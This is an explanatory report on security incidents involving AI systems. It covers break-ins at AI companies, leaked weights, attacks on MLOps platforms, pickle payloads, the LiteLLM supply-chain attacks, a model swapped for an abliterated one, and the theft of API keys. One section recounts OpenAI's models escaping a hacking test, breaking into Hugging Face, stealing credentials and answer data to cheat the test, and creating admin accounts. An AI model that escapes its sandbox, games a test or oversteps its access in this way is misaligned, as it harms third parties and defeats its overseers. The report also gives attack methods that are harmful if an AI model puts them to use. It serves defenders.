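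The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives more detail in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), citing The Washington Post, which had seen a draft of Cathedral's report. The agents exploited flaws in commercial software that Anthropic and other companies use for administration and sales. They reached meeting notes, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack conversations about advanced AI models.

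Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems. These contained business contacts for some customers and partners, and basic records of user accounts. Anthropic said the researchers had not reached customers' messages to Claude, Claude's replies, or the code or weights of its AI systems. It said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It had found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

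Cathedral argued in its draft that ordinary weaknesses in business software were enough to endanger the infrastructure of the most advanced organisations. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, broken some of the bounty's rules and not fully disclosed what it did inside. Cathedral said it had accessed as little data as possible. People familiar with the matter said Cathedral wanted to draw attention to the security problems of leading American AI developers. Cathedral sells security tools, so it also benefits from such attention.

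According to Anthropic, Cathedral had first spent several days trying unsuccessfully to break into Anthropic's own software. The 12 hours therefore probably cover only the successful attempt. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report for The Washington Post. He said the researchers had found a serious problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better, although connecting their software safely is difficult for every company.

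Neither account contains any sign that the agents were close to the weights. The Slack conversations are more worrying for Anthropic because, like the OpenAI forum three years earlier, they could be a source of technical ideas. Neither side has said how much technical detail the conversations contained.

### OpenAI's models inside Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share models and data sets, and it also stores private ones. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 exercises. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that it uses in its products. The models got out of the test environment and onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and searched for them there. The test included 198 exercises that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the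 total but 93% of the exercises that the models discussed with one another.

OpenAI's technical report, published in August, details what the models reached between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 "workers", the parts of Hugging Face's system that process data sets, and gained full control of at least one machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected passwords and keys for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and messaging platform. They went from a single worker to administrative control over several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

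The models also copied private test data. They took a 16-megabyte archive from CyberGym, another collection of hacking exercises, encrypted it, split it into five parts and stored it in a public data set. They then used a forged credential to download a 731-megabyte CyberGym file from a user's account. Such data has some commercial value because developers can't rely on a test once its answers are out. The models also changed one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, but the change never reached the company's products.

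Most of the damage was at Hugging Face, but four accounts on other services were also affected. According to an update OpenAI (2026) added to its first statement, the models relayed their traffic through one account, stored data in another, and only read from the remaining two.

On 19 July the models also gained administrator control of a group of machines in OpenAI's own research network and obtained login tokens connected to the service that stores the company's secrets. OpenAI's staff later removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or its products, and it does not report any copying of weights. It later moved the weights of the models mainly responsible into restricted storage.

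The first public accounts were less complete. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an intruder had accessed "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials. Hugging Face did not yet know which model was behind the attack or whether any customer's data was affected. It found no evidence of tampering with public models, but this does not show whether the intruder copied private ones. OpenAI's report later described the download from a user's account.

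OpenAI did not realise at first that its own models were involved. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI staff to a collection of stolen passwords and keys, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI said in a statement on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the activity on OpenAI's network, but Hugging Face had by then detected, stopped and publicly announced the intrusion into its own systems.

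Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to activity that investigators traced to the models under test. The staff on call decided that the test could continue. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it could have responded faster to some early signals.

The evidence about the intrusion itself is unusually good because the attacker's owner and the victim both had records and compared them. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. The company tried to use commercial AI models for the analysis, but their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands, so it used GLM-5.2, a model from Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings.

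In late July, Hugging Face published a report that ran to 23 printed pages, while OpenAI offered only a short list (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI's full report followed in August.

### Models whose weights did get out

An intruder has stolen the weights of at least one model sold by subscription. NovelAI, a small company that sells AI-written stories and AI-generated pictures, launched an image generator in early October 2022. Three days later, somebody broke into its code repositories. NovelAI confirmed the break-in and the loss of proprietary software and source code. The files soon spread through file-sharing networks, and people who downloaded them found the image models and ran them on their own graphics cards without subscribing.

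NovelAI had built its image generator by taking Stable Diffusion, a model that anyone could download, and training it further on drawings in the style of Japanese animation. The thief therefore obtained the results of that extra training. It had cost far less than training a leading language model, but it produced the product that NovelAI's customers were paying for.

One better-known leak happened without a break-in. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but many people already had them. That July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for the public to download under a licence.

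In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a language model called "Miqu" to Hugging Face, and users noticed that its answers resembled those of a model from the French company Mistral. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. He described it as an old model that Mistral had built by retraining Llama 2. The leaked copy was compressed by storing its weights less precisely, and it carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help identify a copy.

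Meta and Mistral had both given complete copies of the weights to people outside the company, so security on the companies' own computers could not have stopped those people from sharing them. The leaks are therefore weak evidence of how well a provider protects weights that it never hands out. Employees who copy files are a separate problem, because they already have access to the company's systems.

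### Whether anyone has stolen a leading model's weights

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly known case of someone breaking in and stealing a leading closed model's weights. Anthropic says Cathedral did not reach its weights, and the people who described the 2023 break-in at OpenAI said the intruder never got into the systems that held the company's models. NovelAI's stolen model was closed, but it was a specialised version of an open one.

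The lack of a known case is fairly good evidence that the weights of the leading closed models are not circulating openly. The leaks of LLaMA, Miqu and NovelAI's models became public knowledge within days because people had posted the models where others could try them. A leaked copy of Claude or GPT would attract far more attention, even though few people have the computers to run it.

Lists of known incidents overrepresent thieves who publicize their thefts, so they are much weaker evidence about thieves who keep stolen model weights to themselves. Lapsus$ wanted publicity because its threats to publish files depended on victims believing that it had them. A government would gain nothing by announcing a theft, and a competitor that announced one would risk being sued.

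A company may not know that someone has broken in. Midnight Blizzard had access to Microsoft's email for about six weeks before the company noticed. A company that does find out may not disclose it, as OpenAI did not for more than a year after the break-in at its forum. The value of a company's statement that it has "no evidence" of theft depends on how much its systems recorded.

Past incidents may also be a poor guide to the next few years. OpenAI's report warns that criminals and hostile states will probably soon use groups of AI agents like the ones that entered Hugging Face, and that these will be more sophisticated. OpenAI's own models found previously unknown software flaws and shared what they learned with one another. An outside attacker would still have to find a leading model's weights and move a very large amount of data without setting off an alarm. The Hugging Face intrusion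 did not test either step.

Anthropic says Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek were still querying Claude in distillation campaigns in July 2026. If Anthropic's account is right, these companies probably did not have the weights of the models they were querying, because with the weights they could have run the models on their own computers and seen the hidden reasoning and exact probabilities that the API withholds. A government could still have stolen the weights and kept them from its own country's companies.

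## Attacks on training systems and model platforms

Engineers who train a model keep copies of its weights in addition to those on the servers that customers use. They often also keep several versions from earlier attempts, along with the data and code they used. Many engineers train models on platforms rented from Microsoft, Google or Amazon, where a thief with an engineer's login can do whatever the engineer can. Most of the models on these platforms belong to the providers' customers, such as banks and hospitals.

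### The training pipeline

Suppose a bank uses a rented platform to train a model that spots fraudulent card payments. The bank keeps past payment records in a data store, a large collection of files in the cloud. A data scientist writes the training code in a notebook, a web page that shows code beside its results, and saves the finished code in a repository. The code starts a training job on rented computers, which read the payment records and adjust the model's weights.

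The data scientist repeats the job many times with different settings. An experiment tracker records the settings and results of each attempt, and a storage area holds the resulting weights. The bank enters the best version in its model registry, a catalogue of models ready for use. The platform then loads this version at an endpoint, the address where the bank's payment system sends each new payment to be scored.

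| Stage | What opens it | What an intruder could copy | What an intruder could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data store | A storage key or cloud login | Payment records | The "fraud" labels, so that the model learns to ignore some frauds |
| Notebook | The data scientist's login | Code, results and any passwords typed into the page | The code for the next attempt |
| Code repository | An access token | Training code and methods | Code that the platform may fetch and run automatically |
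| Training job | A login that controls the rented computers | Data, code and passwords in the computers' settings | The weights during training |
| Experiment tracker and its storage | A username and password, or a storage key | Weights from every saved attempt | The saved weights |
| Model registry | A cloud login | The best model and its description | The version that goes into service |
| Endpoint | An administrator's login | Incoming payments, their scores and the model | The model that gives the scores |

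Each stage must log in to the next. The notebook needs a password for the tracker, for example, and the training job needs a key to the data store. Engineers often save these credentials where their programs can read them, so an intruder who gets into one stage may be able to use the credentials saved there to get into others.

### IBM's tests with stolen logins

In January 2025, *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes* showed what an intruder could do with a stolen login on three platforms for machine-learning operations (MLOps): Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning, Google's Vertex AI and BigML. Hawkins and Thompson, who wrote the paper, are members of X-Force Red, a team of professional hackers at IBM that companies hire to test their defences. The attacks don't need a flaw in the platform, because the intruder uses the same functions as the login's owner.

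One Azure example starts with device-code phishing. Microsoft lets people log in on a device without a keyboard by typing a short code into a web page on another device. The attacker requests such a code and persuades a data scientist to enter it. The page is genuine, but Microsoft then sends the access token, a temporary digital pass, to the attacker's device. The attacker can use it to list and download the data scientist's models.

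In the BigML example, the intruder finds a customer's key in code published on GitHub and uses it to download private data sets. BigML's keys do not expire, so one published years ago may still work. In the Google example, which takes longer, the intruder infects an employee's computer, gains wider rights in the company's network and moves to a machine-learning engineer's computer. There he copies the access tokens that Google's software has stored, tells Vertex AI to export a model to cloud storage, and downloads the model.

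Hawkins and Thompson use "model extraction" to mean an intruder downloading a model with the owner's key. Researchers also use the term for a very different attack, rebuilding a model from its answers to queries. Tramèr and colleagues needed 1,150 queries to reconstruct a credit-risk model on BigML this way.

*Becoming the trainer*, a second study, by Hawkins, follows the connections between the stages. It again covers Azure Machine Learning, along with Amazon's SageMaker and MLflow, an open-source experiment tracker and model registry. In one scenario, an intruder steals a data scientist's Azure login from their computer and opens a notebook that contains the MLflow username and password in plain text. The intruder can then download the models stored in MLflow as well.

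In another scenario, an intruder finds an access token for a company's code repository on a shared drive and uses it to add a few lines to a training project. When SageMaker later fetches and runs the updated code, the intruder gains control of the training computer, whose settings often contain passwords for the tracker or the data store. In a third scenario, the intruder reaches the same kind of computer through the script that runs whenever a notebook starts, but this requires a login with full rights over SageMaker.

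An intruder can steal a finished model from SageMaker with a login that can only read the registry and the storage behind it. Replacing a model also requires permission to write to the storage, but read access to SageMaker itself is still enough, because the registry points to files kept elsewhere. A company that restricts who can edit its registry may therefore leave its models open to changes.

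Hawkins reports that he and his colleagues have used these attacks in tests for clients. This makes the study better evidence than a demonstration on a system the researchers built themselves. He doesn't say how many clients were vulnerable, and neither study identifies a criminal who has stolen a model this way.

Detection is difficult because a data scientist might take any one of the intruder's steps during normal work. Hawkins therefore looks for combinations of steps. His rule for theft from SageMaker searches for one account, at one network address, that lists the models, reads a model's description and downloads files within 24 hours. If the account also uploads a file, his rule for tampering applies. On Azure, he has to combine two sets of logs because one records the files somebody read or replaced and the other records the models they looked up.

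These rules will flag some legitimate work, and a patient thief could evade them by spreading the steps over several days. MLflow doesn't record enough for such a search unless its owner changes the settings. One of Hawkins's suggested searches looks for the name of MLOKit, the tool IBM published to automate the attacks, so it would catch only an intruder who hadn't disguised the tool. IBM released MLOKit so that companies could rehearse an attack and test their alarms, but thieves can also download it.

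The platform itself can also expose credentials. Hawkins and Thompson cite a finding by Nitesh Surana of the security company Trend Micro that Azure Machine Learning wrote some credentials unencrypted into logs in the customer's storage. Microsoft fixed the flaw in 2023.

### Model files that run code

An intruder who can replace a model file may be able to take over the computer that loads it. This is possible with pickle, a common way of saving objects from the programming language Python. The three numbers of the toy model that scored "Good morning!" could be saved as the plain text "2, −3, 0.1". A pickle file instead contains instructions for rebuilding the object, such as "make a list" and "put 2 in it", which Python carries out when it loads the file. Some objects need a particular function to rebuild them, so the instructions can also tell Python to run a named function. Python doesn't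 check that the function has anything to do with the model.

Hawkins showed how an attacker could use a stolen model to get back into the platform it came from. He downloaded a model from SageMaker, found that it was a pickle file, and replaced the original with a pickle file containing a malicious command. When the platform loaded the file, the command opened a connection to his computer that let him control the endpoint. He did the same on Azure. Somebody would soon notice that the whole model had been replaced, as it was in his demonstration, but he notes that an attacker could add the command to a working model instead.

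Developers also download models from strangers. According to Hawkins and Thompson, attackers planted commands of this kind in over 100 models on Hugging Face. The storage link that Microsoft's researchers published by mistake created a similar danger, because the models stored there used pickle. Other formats, such as safetensors, store only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them, so loading the weights file doesn't run hidden commands.

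A safer format doesn't protect someone who downloads the wrong model and runs the programs that come with it. SkillSafe's *Open-OSS/privacy-filter* describes malicious software that the security company HiddenLayer found on Hugging Face in 2026, in a repository that imitated a release by OpenAI. HiddenLayer connected it to six more repositories under the name "anthfu", one letter away from that of the well-known developer "antfu". These repositories were named after newly released models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

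### Reaching another customer's models

Cloud providers run many customers' work on shared machines and rely on software to keep that work separate. AI platforms also let customers run their own code, as a training job or inside a model. An attacker can therefore open an ordinary account, pay for a little computing time and look for flaws in that separation from inside, without needing anyone else's password.

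The security company Wiz found such a gap at Microsoft in August 2021. Cosmos DB, a Microsoft database service, included notebooks in which customers could analyse their data. Several errors in the notebook feature let one customer obtain the main keys to other customers' databases and use them to read, change or delete data. Microsoft switched off the feature within 48 hours of hearing about the errors and said it had found no sign that anyone else had exploited them. But the keys would work until their owners replaced them, so Microsoft also had to ask more than 30% of the service's customers to replace theirs.

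In 2024 Wiz described a more direct route to AI models at the German software company SAP. Its researchers started a normal training job on SAP AI Core, got around the restrictions on what the job could contact, and found internal services that required no password. They could read other customers' training data, code, and passwords for accounts at other cloud companies. They also gained administrator rights over the group of machines that ran all customers' jobs. Wiz reported the flaws in January, and SAP had fixed them by May. SAP said nobody had compromised customer data.

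The same year, Wiz used a pickle file against Hugging Face, which runs models for customers as well as storing them. The researchers uploaded a model containing a command. When Hugging Face's service loaded the model, the command ran, and the researchers gained further rights on machines shared with other customers. An attacker could have used those rights to reach private models. Hugging Face fixed the problems with Wiz's help.

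Google's Vertex AI platform had a narrower flaw. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks reported in November 2024 that an attacker who persuaded a company to load a malicious model onto the platform could use it to copy the company's other fine-tuned models from the same project. The attack was limited to that project, but a company that kept all its models in one project could have had them all copied. Google changed the platform to prevent this.

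Both security companies sell protection for cloud systems and gain from publicity about such flaws, but the providers' repairs confirm that the flaws were real. There is no public evidence that a thief used any of the four before the researchers did. A provider may struggle to rule this out, since an intruder would have looked like a paying customer until he accessed someone else's data.

### The two attacks on LiteLLM

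A company that secures its own pipeline still depends on software written by others. LiteLLM is an open-source tool that lets a program use more than 100 language models through one interface. Companies also run it as a gateway, a server that passes their staff's requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers and stores the keys for all of them. Attackers planted malicious software in LiteLLM twice in 2026, and both times they tried to steal the passwords and keys of the people who installed it.

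The March attack started with Trivy, a tool that LiteLLM's developers used to scan their releases for security flaws. On 19 March attackers changed the version labels of a Trivy component on GitHub so that they pointed to a malicious version, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. LiteLLM's developers believe this version stole the credentials they used to publish LiteLLM. On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software.

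According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious versions searched for cloud logins, database passwords, keys for connecting to other machines, and secrets in a computer's settings. They encrypted what they found and sent it to an address that looked like one of LiteLLM's. Anyone whose software automatically installed the newest LiteLLM that day was at risk, including people who used another tool that depended on it. The official packaged version of the gateway was safe because it specified the exact versions of its components to install.

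A mistake in the attackers' code exposed them, and they might otherwise have gone unnoticed for much longer. One of the two versions ran every time Python started, and each run started Python again. The copies multiplied until a programmer named McMahon found his machine unresponsive and traced the problem to LiteLLM. Snyk reports that news of his findings spread across programmers' forums within an hour.

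Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM says they were available for about 40 minutes, from 10:39 UTC. NHS Digital, which issues security alerts to England's health service, says PyPI blocked them at 13:38, three hours after the upload. LiteLLM advised anyone who had installed the tool before 16:00 to check their systems, so it is safer to assume the longer period.

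The developers then rebuilt their release process with stronger checks, but these didn't prevent the second attack. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces it to a mistake in May, when one of the developers published a file containing the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. The team noticed quickly and removed the file but forgot to cancel the key, and somebody used it on 10 October, more than four months later.

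Inside the agent system, the attacker found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of all LiteLLM's code. The system only needed to propose code changes, which a much more limited token would have allowed. The attacker used the owner's token to plant small programs that collected more credentials, including the tokens of two engineers. According to Wang, the attacker was mainly looking for keys to AI providers' models.

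Normally, one engineer starts a release and a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office approves it. To publish fixes faster, the company had relaxed the rule that week so that any two engineers could release a new version. The attacker redirected the release system to his own code on 21 October, started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. He could have removed the rule with the owner's token, but Wang thinks he used separate identities to attract less attention.

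The malicious version was on PyPI from about 11:40 to 13:23 UTC, and LiteLLM took nearly an hour longer to remove the packaged copies because it had to wake the people with access. LiteLLM acknowledges that its own system built and signed the release. A user who checked the digital signature would have found it valid, because it only proved that the file came from that system.

*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. One company's automatic systems may download the same package many times, so this isn't the number of victims. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models they gave access to. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October. Australian police have charged two men over alleged membership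 of TeamPCP, which investigators connect with the March attack, but Martin describes the October attacker as unidentified.

A gateway can also leak keys through ordinary programming errors. In March 2026 LiteLLM found that one of its safety features could copy keys and other credentials from requests into logs that administrators could read. Later that year it fixed a flaw in the code that checks customers' keys, and another that let outsiders bypass the login under certain conditions. These flaws mattered most for companies that had left their gateways reachable from the internet.

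According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* on the incident, attackers published a malicious version of the AI company Mistral's own Python package, which customers use to access its models, in May 2026 as part of a campaign that affected more than 170 other packages.

### The breach at Mercor

Of the victims of the March attack, Mercor, which investors valued at $10 billion, held the most revealing information about AI companies' secrets. It recruits doctors, lawyers, writers and other experts to produce training data. Fortune (2026) reports that its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor therefore holds material from several competing developers, and some of it could show which skills each is trying to improve.

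Mercor told reporters that it was one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM attack, that it had contained the incident, and that outside experts were investigating. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data. Mercor's spokesperson did not immediately answer questions about the claim, according to Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*.

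Other reports put the claim higher. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), a service that tracks attacks, gives a total of about four terabytes, including 939 gigabytes of source code. Lapsus$ published a sample that appeared to contain Slack messages and records from a system for tracking staff requests. The sample suggests somebody copied internal files, but it doesn't confirm the total. SC Media's *AI startup Mercor confirms security incident linked to LiteLLM supply chain attack* notes that nobody had explained how Lapsus$ got data from an attack attributed to TeamPCP.

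It is even less certain whether the thieves got AI developers' training methods. Fortune says reports that customers' data sets and details of secret projects had leaked are unconfirmed. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). A class action followed on behalf of more than 40,000 people. Meta may have suspended work because it knew of a serious loss, but a cautious customer would probably do the same after any break-in at a supplier.

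If the thieves did get instructions for the experts or examples of their work, none of the developers could have prevented it by protecting its own computers better.

### The swapped model at Prime Intellect

An intruder can harm a machine-learning service without taking anything from it. Prime Intellect, an American company, rents out access to open models. In November 2026, somebody replaced one of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Anyone can download that model, so there was no reason to steal it.

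Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* dates the incident from 01:24 UTC on 8 November to 06:35 on 10 November, a little over 53 hours. An intruder installed a public copy of the same model that somebody had "abliterated", meaning they had altered its weights to stop it refusing requests. Everything around the model stayed the same, including the settings and the software that splits text into tokens.

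The company later tested the substitute. Its scores were unaffected on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and on τ-bench, which tests how well a model uses tools and follows rules. On three collections of harmful requests, the results were very different:

| Test | Requests | Refusals by the original | Refusals by the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 98 | 1 |
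| StrongREJECT | 313 | 304 | 2 |
| HarmBench | 240 | 198 | 0 |

A customer who checked the service with science questions would not have noticed the swap. Ten requests from JailbreakBench would have exposed it, because the original model would normally refuse almost all of them and the substitute almost none. But that test works only for this kind of change. An intruder who altered a model's answers about one company, or made a fraud detector ignore one merchant, would leave the model's general ability and refusals unchanged.

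Prime Intellect says it has found no evidence that the intruder recorded customers' requests or reached its other systems. It recovered every version of a program the intruder had used to relay traffic, examined the disks and memory of the machines involved, and found nothing that read or transferred the requests. This evidence is fairly detailed but comes only from the company. Prime Intellect doesn't keep customers' requests, which protects their privacy but also means it can't search the answers for harmful ones. It advised customers to check their own records if they had relied on the model's refusals.

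*Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the incident became public through OpenRouter, which directs customers' requests to companies like Prime Intellect. OpenRouter told customers that the intruder had administrator access. Prime Intellect has not disclosed how the intruder obtained that access or how many requests the substitute model answered.

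## Stolen accounts and keys

The October attacker on LiteLLM was testing stolen logins. A thief who runs models with such a login never obtains the models' weights or code. The victim is usually a company that rents a model, rather than the provider that made it.

### How a key gets out

An API key is a password that a program sends to a service with each request. The service answers the request and charges the account that the key belongs to. In Microsoft's cloud, Azure, a key is a string of 52 random letters and digits, according to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), a document from a lawsuit over stolen keys. There are more than 10⁸⁰ such strings, so a thief can't guess one and has to find a copy. A program can't approve a login on a phone, so anyone with the key can normally use it from anywhere.

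Many copies of keys are in public code. A programmer types a key into a program while testing it, forgets the key is there and publishes the code, where thieves find the key with search tools. Mobile apps contain keys too. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic describes a French-speaking criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps, converted them back into readable code and searched them with TruffleHog, a scanner that companies also use to check their own code. The criminal used ten rented computers, which sent the confirmed finds to a chat group with over 100 categories.

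A customer can also lose a key without making a mistake. Other criminals in the same network stole victims' AI keys from the victims' business software suppliers. One attacker used such a key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

### From a stolen login to a resold service

Brucato (2024), in *LLMjacking*, introduced the term "LLMjacking" for running a language model on somebody else's account. Brucato, who works for the cloud security company Sysdig, investigated a case in which attackers broke into a server through an outdated version of Laravel, a toolkit for building websites, and found logins for the victim's cloud account.

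The attackers had a script that could test stolen logins at ten AI services, including those of Microsoft, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not IBM's. At Amazon, they requested an answer with an impossible length of minus one token. If the login could run the model, Amazon's service returned an error about the length; otherwise it refused access. The model never produced any text, so the victim had little reason to notice. The script also checked whether the victim was recording prompts and answers.

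A thief can sell access by setting up a reverse proxy, a server that holds stolen keys and attaches one to each buyer's request before forwarding it. The buyers never see the keys, so they can't copy them and stop paying. The proxy resellers that supply Chinese AI developers use a similar arrangement. Brucato found signs of a free program called OAI Reverse Proxy in the attackers' requests and inferred that the attackers meant to sell access, although he did not observe a sale.

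### What a victim can lose in a day

Brucato calculated the worst case from Amazon's limits on use. A customer could process up to 500,000 tokens a minute in each region (a group of data centres), and he assumed that the thief would use four regions at once:

500,000 tokens × 1,440 minutes × 4 regions = 2.88 billion tokens a day

Anthropic's Claude 2 cost an average of $16 per million tokens if half were input and half output, which gives a loss of $46,080 a day. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) raised the estimate to over $100,000 for the more expensive Claude 3 Opus. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, an average of $15, so the same volume would cost $43,200. The limits date from 2024, and a large customer's limits may now be much higher.

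Few thieves would run a model at its limit all day. On 11 July 2024, Sysdig recorded 61,000 requests to Amazon's model service in three hours. If each request had 1,500 tokens of input and 500 of output, it would cost two cents at the Opus 4.6 price. Those three hours would cost $1,220, and a full day at the same rate would cost $9,760. The stolen key in Anthropic's report stayed in use for three weeks, and even this lower rate would add up to about $205,000 over that time. Long conversations cost more, because the program usually sends the earlier messages again with each new one.

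A customer whose key is stolen probably has to pay for the thief's use. The customer agreement quoted in Microsoft's complaint requires customers to control their users' access and makes them responsible for any use that breaks the agreement. The clause doesn't mention stolen keys, and a customer could argue that a thief is not one of its users. Microsoft could cancel the charges, but the clause doesn't oblige it to. The company told the court that the thieves had used up balances its customers had paid for, and it also counted the stolen service as its own loss. It did not say whether it had refunded the customers.

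### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' keys to make prohibited pictures with the Azure OpenAI Service, through which it rents out OpenAI's models. It blamed a group it calls Storm-2139. The keys belonged to several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft told a court that it did not know exactly how the group had obtained all of them. The same day, it wrote in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) that members had collected exposed credentials from public sources.

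According to Microsoft, the group's "creators" wrote the tools, "providers" adapted and sold them, often at several levels of service, and "users" made the pictures. One tool, de3u, let people who couldn't program request pictures from OpenAI's DALL-E model. The other, a reverse proxy with the same name as the one Brucato had found, forwarded the requests to Microsoft with stolen keys. Buyers also received instructions for making forbidden material, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. Three of the users do not appear to have made anything that Microsoft prohibits, so they may just have wanted cheap access.

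Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024, the date given in Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). In February 2025 it named four of the alleged creators and providers:

- Arian Yadegarnia, known as "Fiz", of Iran
- Alan Krysiak, known as "Drago", of the United Kingdom
- Ricky Yuen, known as "cg-dot", of Hong Kong
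- Phát Phùng Tấn, known as "Asakuri", of Vietnam

It had also identified people in Illinois and Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It said it was preparing to refer the matter to police in the United States and abroad.

The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the group depended on. After the court papers became public in January, suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another, and others published the lawyers' personal details. The sender of one email claimed that a single proxy had more than 3,500 users and that the group might have stolen millions of dollars' worth of service. Microsoft published the email but didn't confirm the figures.

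Microsoft presents this reaction as evidence that the lawsuit was a strong deterrent. But the company had cancelled and replaced the stolen keys by September 2024, three months before it sued, and it told the court that the thieves would otherwise have kept using them. Its complaint also alleges that the scheme continued in some form until at least January 2025, even after the keys were replaced.

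No arrest or judgment in the case has been publicly reported. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's operations up to June 2026, calls the group FizzDogg and reports only that Microsoft seized its domains. It also mentions arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt in two other cases.

### From free chat to automated attacks

Sysdig at first saw thieves use only models that the victim had already enabled. By September 2024, it had seen them enable other models themselves, so a company that had never used a language model could be billed for one. Some thieves had also stopped avoiding accounts that recorded prompts and instead turned the recording off.

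Sysdig could read the prompts of thieves who hadn't checked whether they were being recorded. About 95% of the prompts were role-play, mostly sexual. One thief was a student at a Russian university who needed help with his final-year project, a chatbot to tell students their timetables and grades. He could not easily have bought access, because Amazon had restricted its services in Russia over the war in Ukraine. These were the less careful thieves, and professional criminals may use stolen models differently.

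Thieves also look for models that need no key. A company may run an open model on its own server and leave it reachable from the internet without a password, or expose a gateway connected to its paid accounts. Techzine describes an operation in December 2025 and January 2026 that found such systems and resold access through a marketplace called silver.inc. In *Proof Over Prediction*, the security company Zenity reports that by August 2026 it had caught attackers using its decoy AI systems to run AI agents against other organisations.

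Symantec, another security company, captured the full instructions for an agent of this kind in the summer of 2026. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, reports that the agent's operators sent the instructions to a decoy they mistook for an unprotected model. They instructed the model to find new targets, break into them, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. It could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The owner of the hijacked model would pay for the computing, and the operators would avoid provider bans on their own accounts.

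The decoy did not carry out the instructions, so they show what the operators intended, not what the agent had achieved. Symantec's decoy also received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were searches for usable models, attempts to use stolen keys or searches for files that might contain passwords. An exposed model is therefore likely to receive such requests, though many of those recorded may have come from automatic scanners that never return.

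### The group that reached Claude Mythos

Most people who steal access want something they could have bought, perhaps under another name. But in April 2026, a small group reportedly obtained a model that was not for sale, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and withheld it from general release because it could break into computer systems. It gave access to some 40 or more selected companies and institutions so that they could strengthen their defences, according to Tech Brew (2026).

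Bloomberg reported on 21 April that members of a private chat on the messaging service Discord had been using Mythos since the day it was announced. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, they combined the contractor's access with a guess at the model's online location, based on Anthropic's past practices. Hackers had obtained information about those practices from Mercor, the training-data company caught up in the first LiteLLM attack. If that is right, the Mercor breach helped outsiders reach one of Anthropic's most closely guarded products within weeks.

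SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration, and said it had not used the model for cybersecurity. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. According to The Next Web, the company had seen no evidence of effects on its core systems or on anything beyond the supplier's systems. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome. Nothing in the reports suggests that the group obtained the model's weights.

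David Lindner, security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the selected companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. That argument is persuasive, but he offered no evidence for his other claim, that if a Discord group had reached the model, China already had too. A state would have had the same opportunities and more resources, but it may not have used them.

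### Limiting the damage

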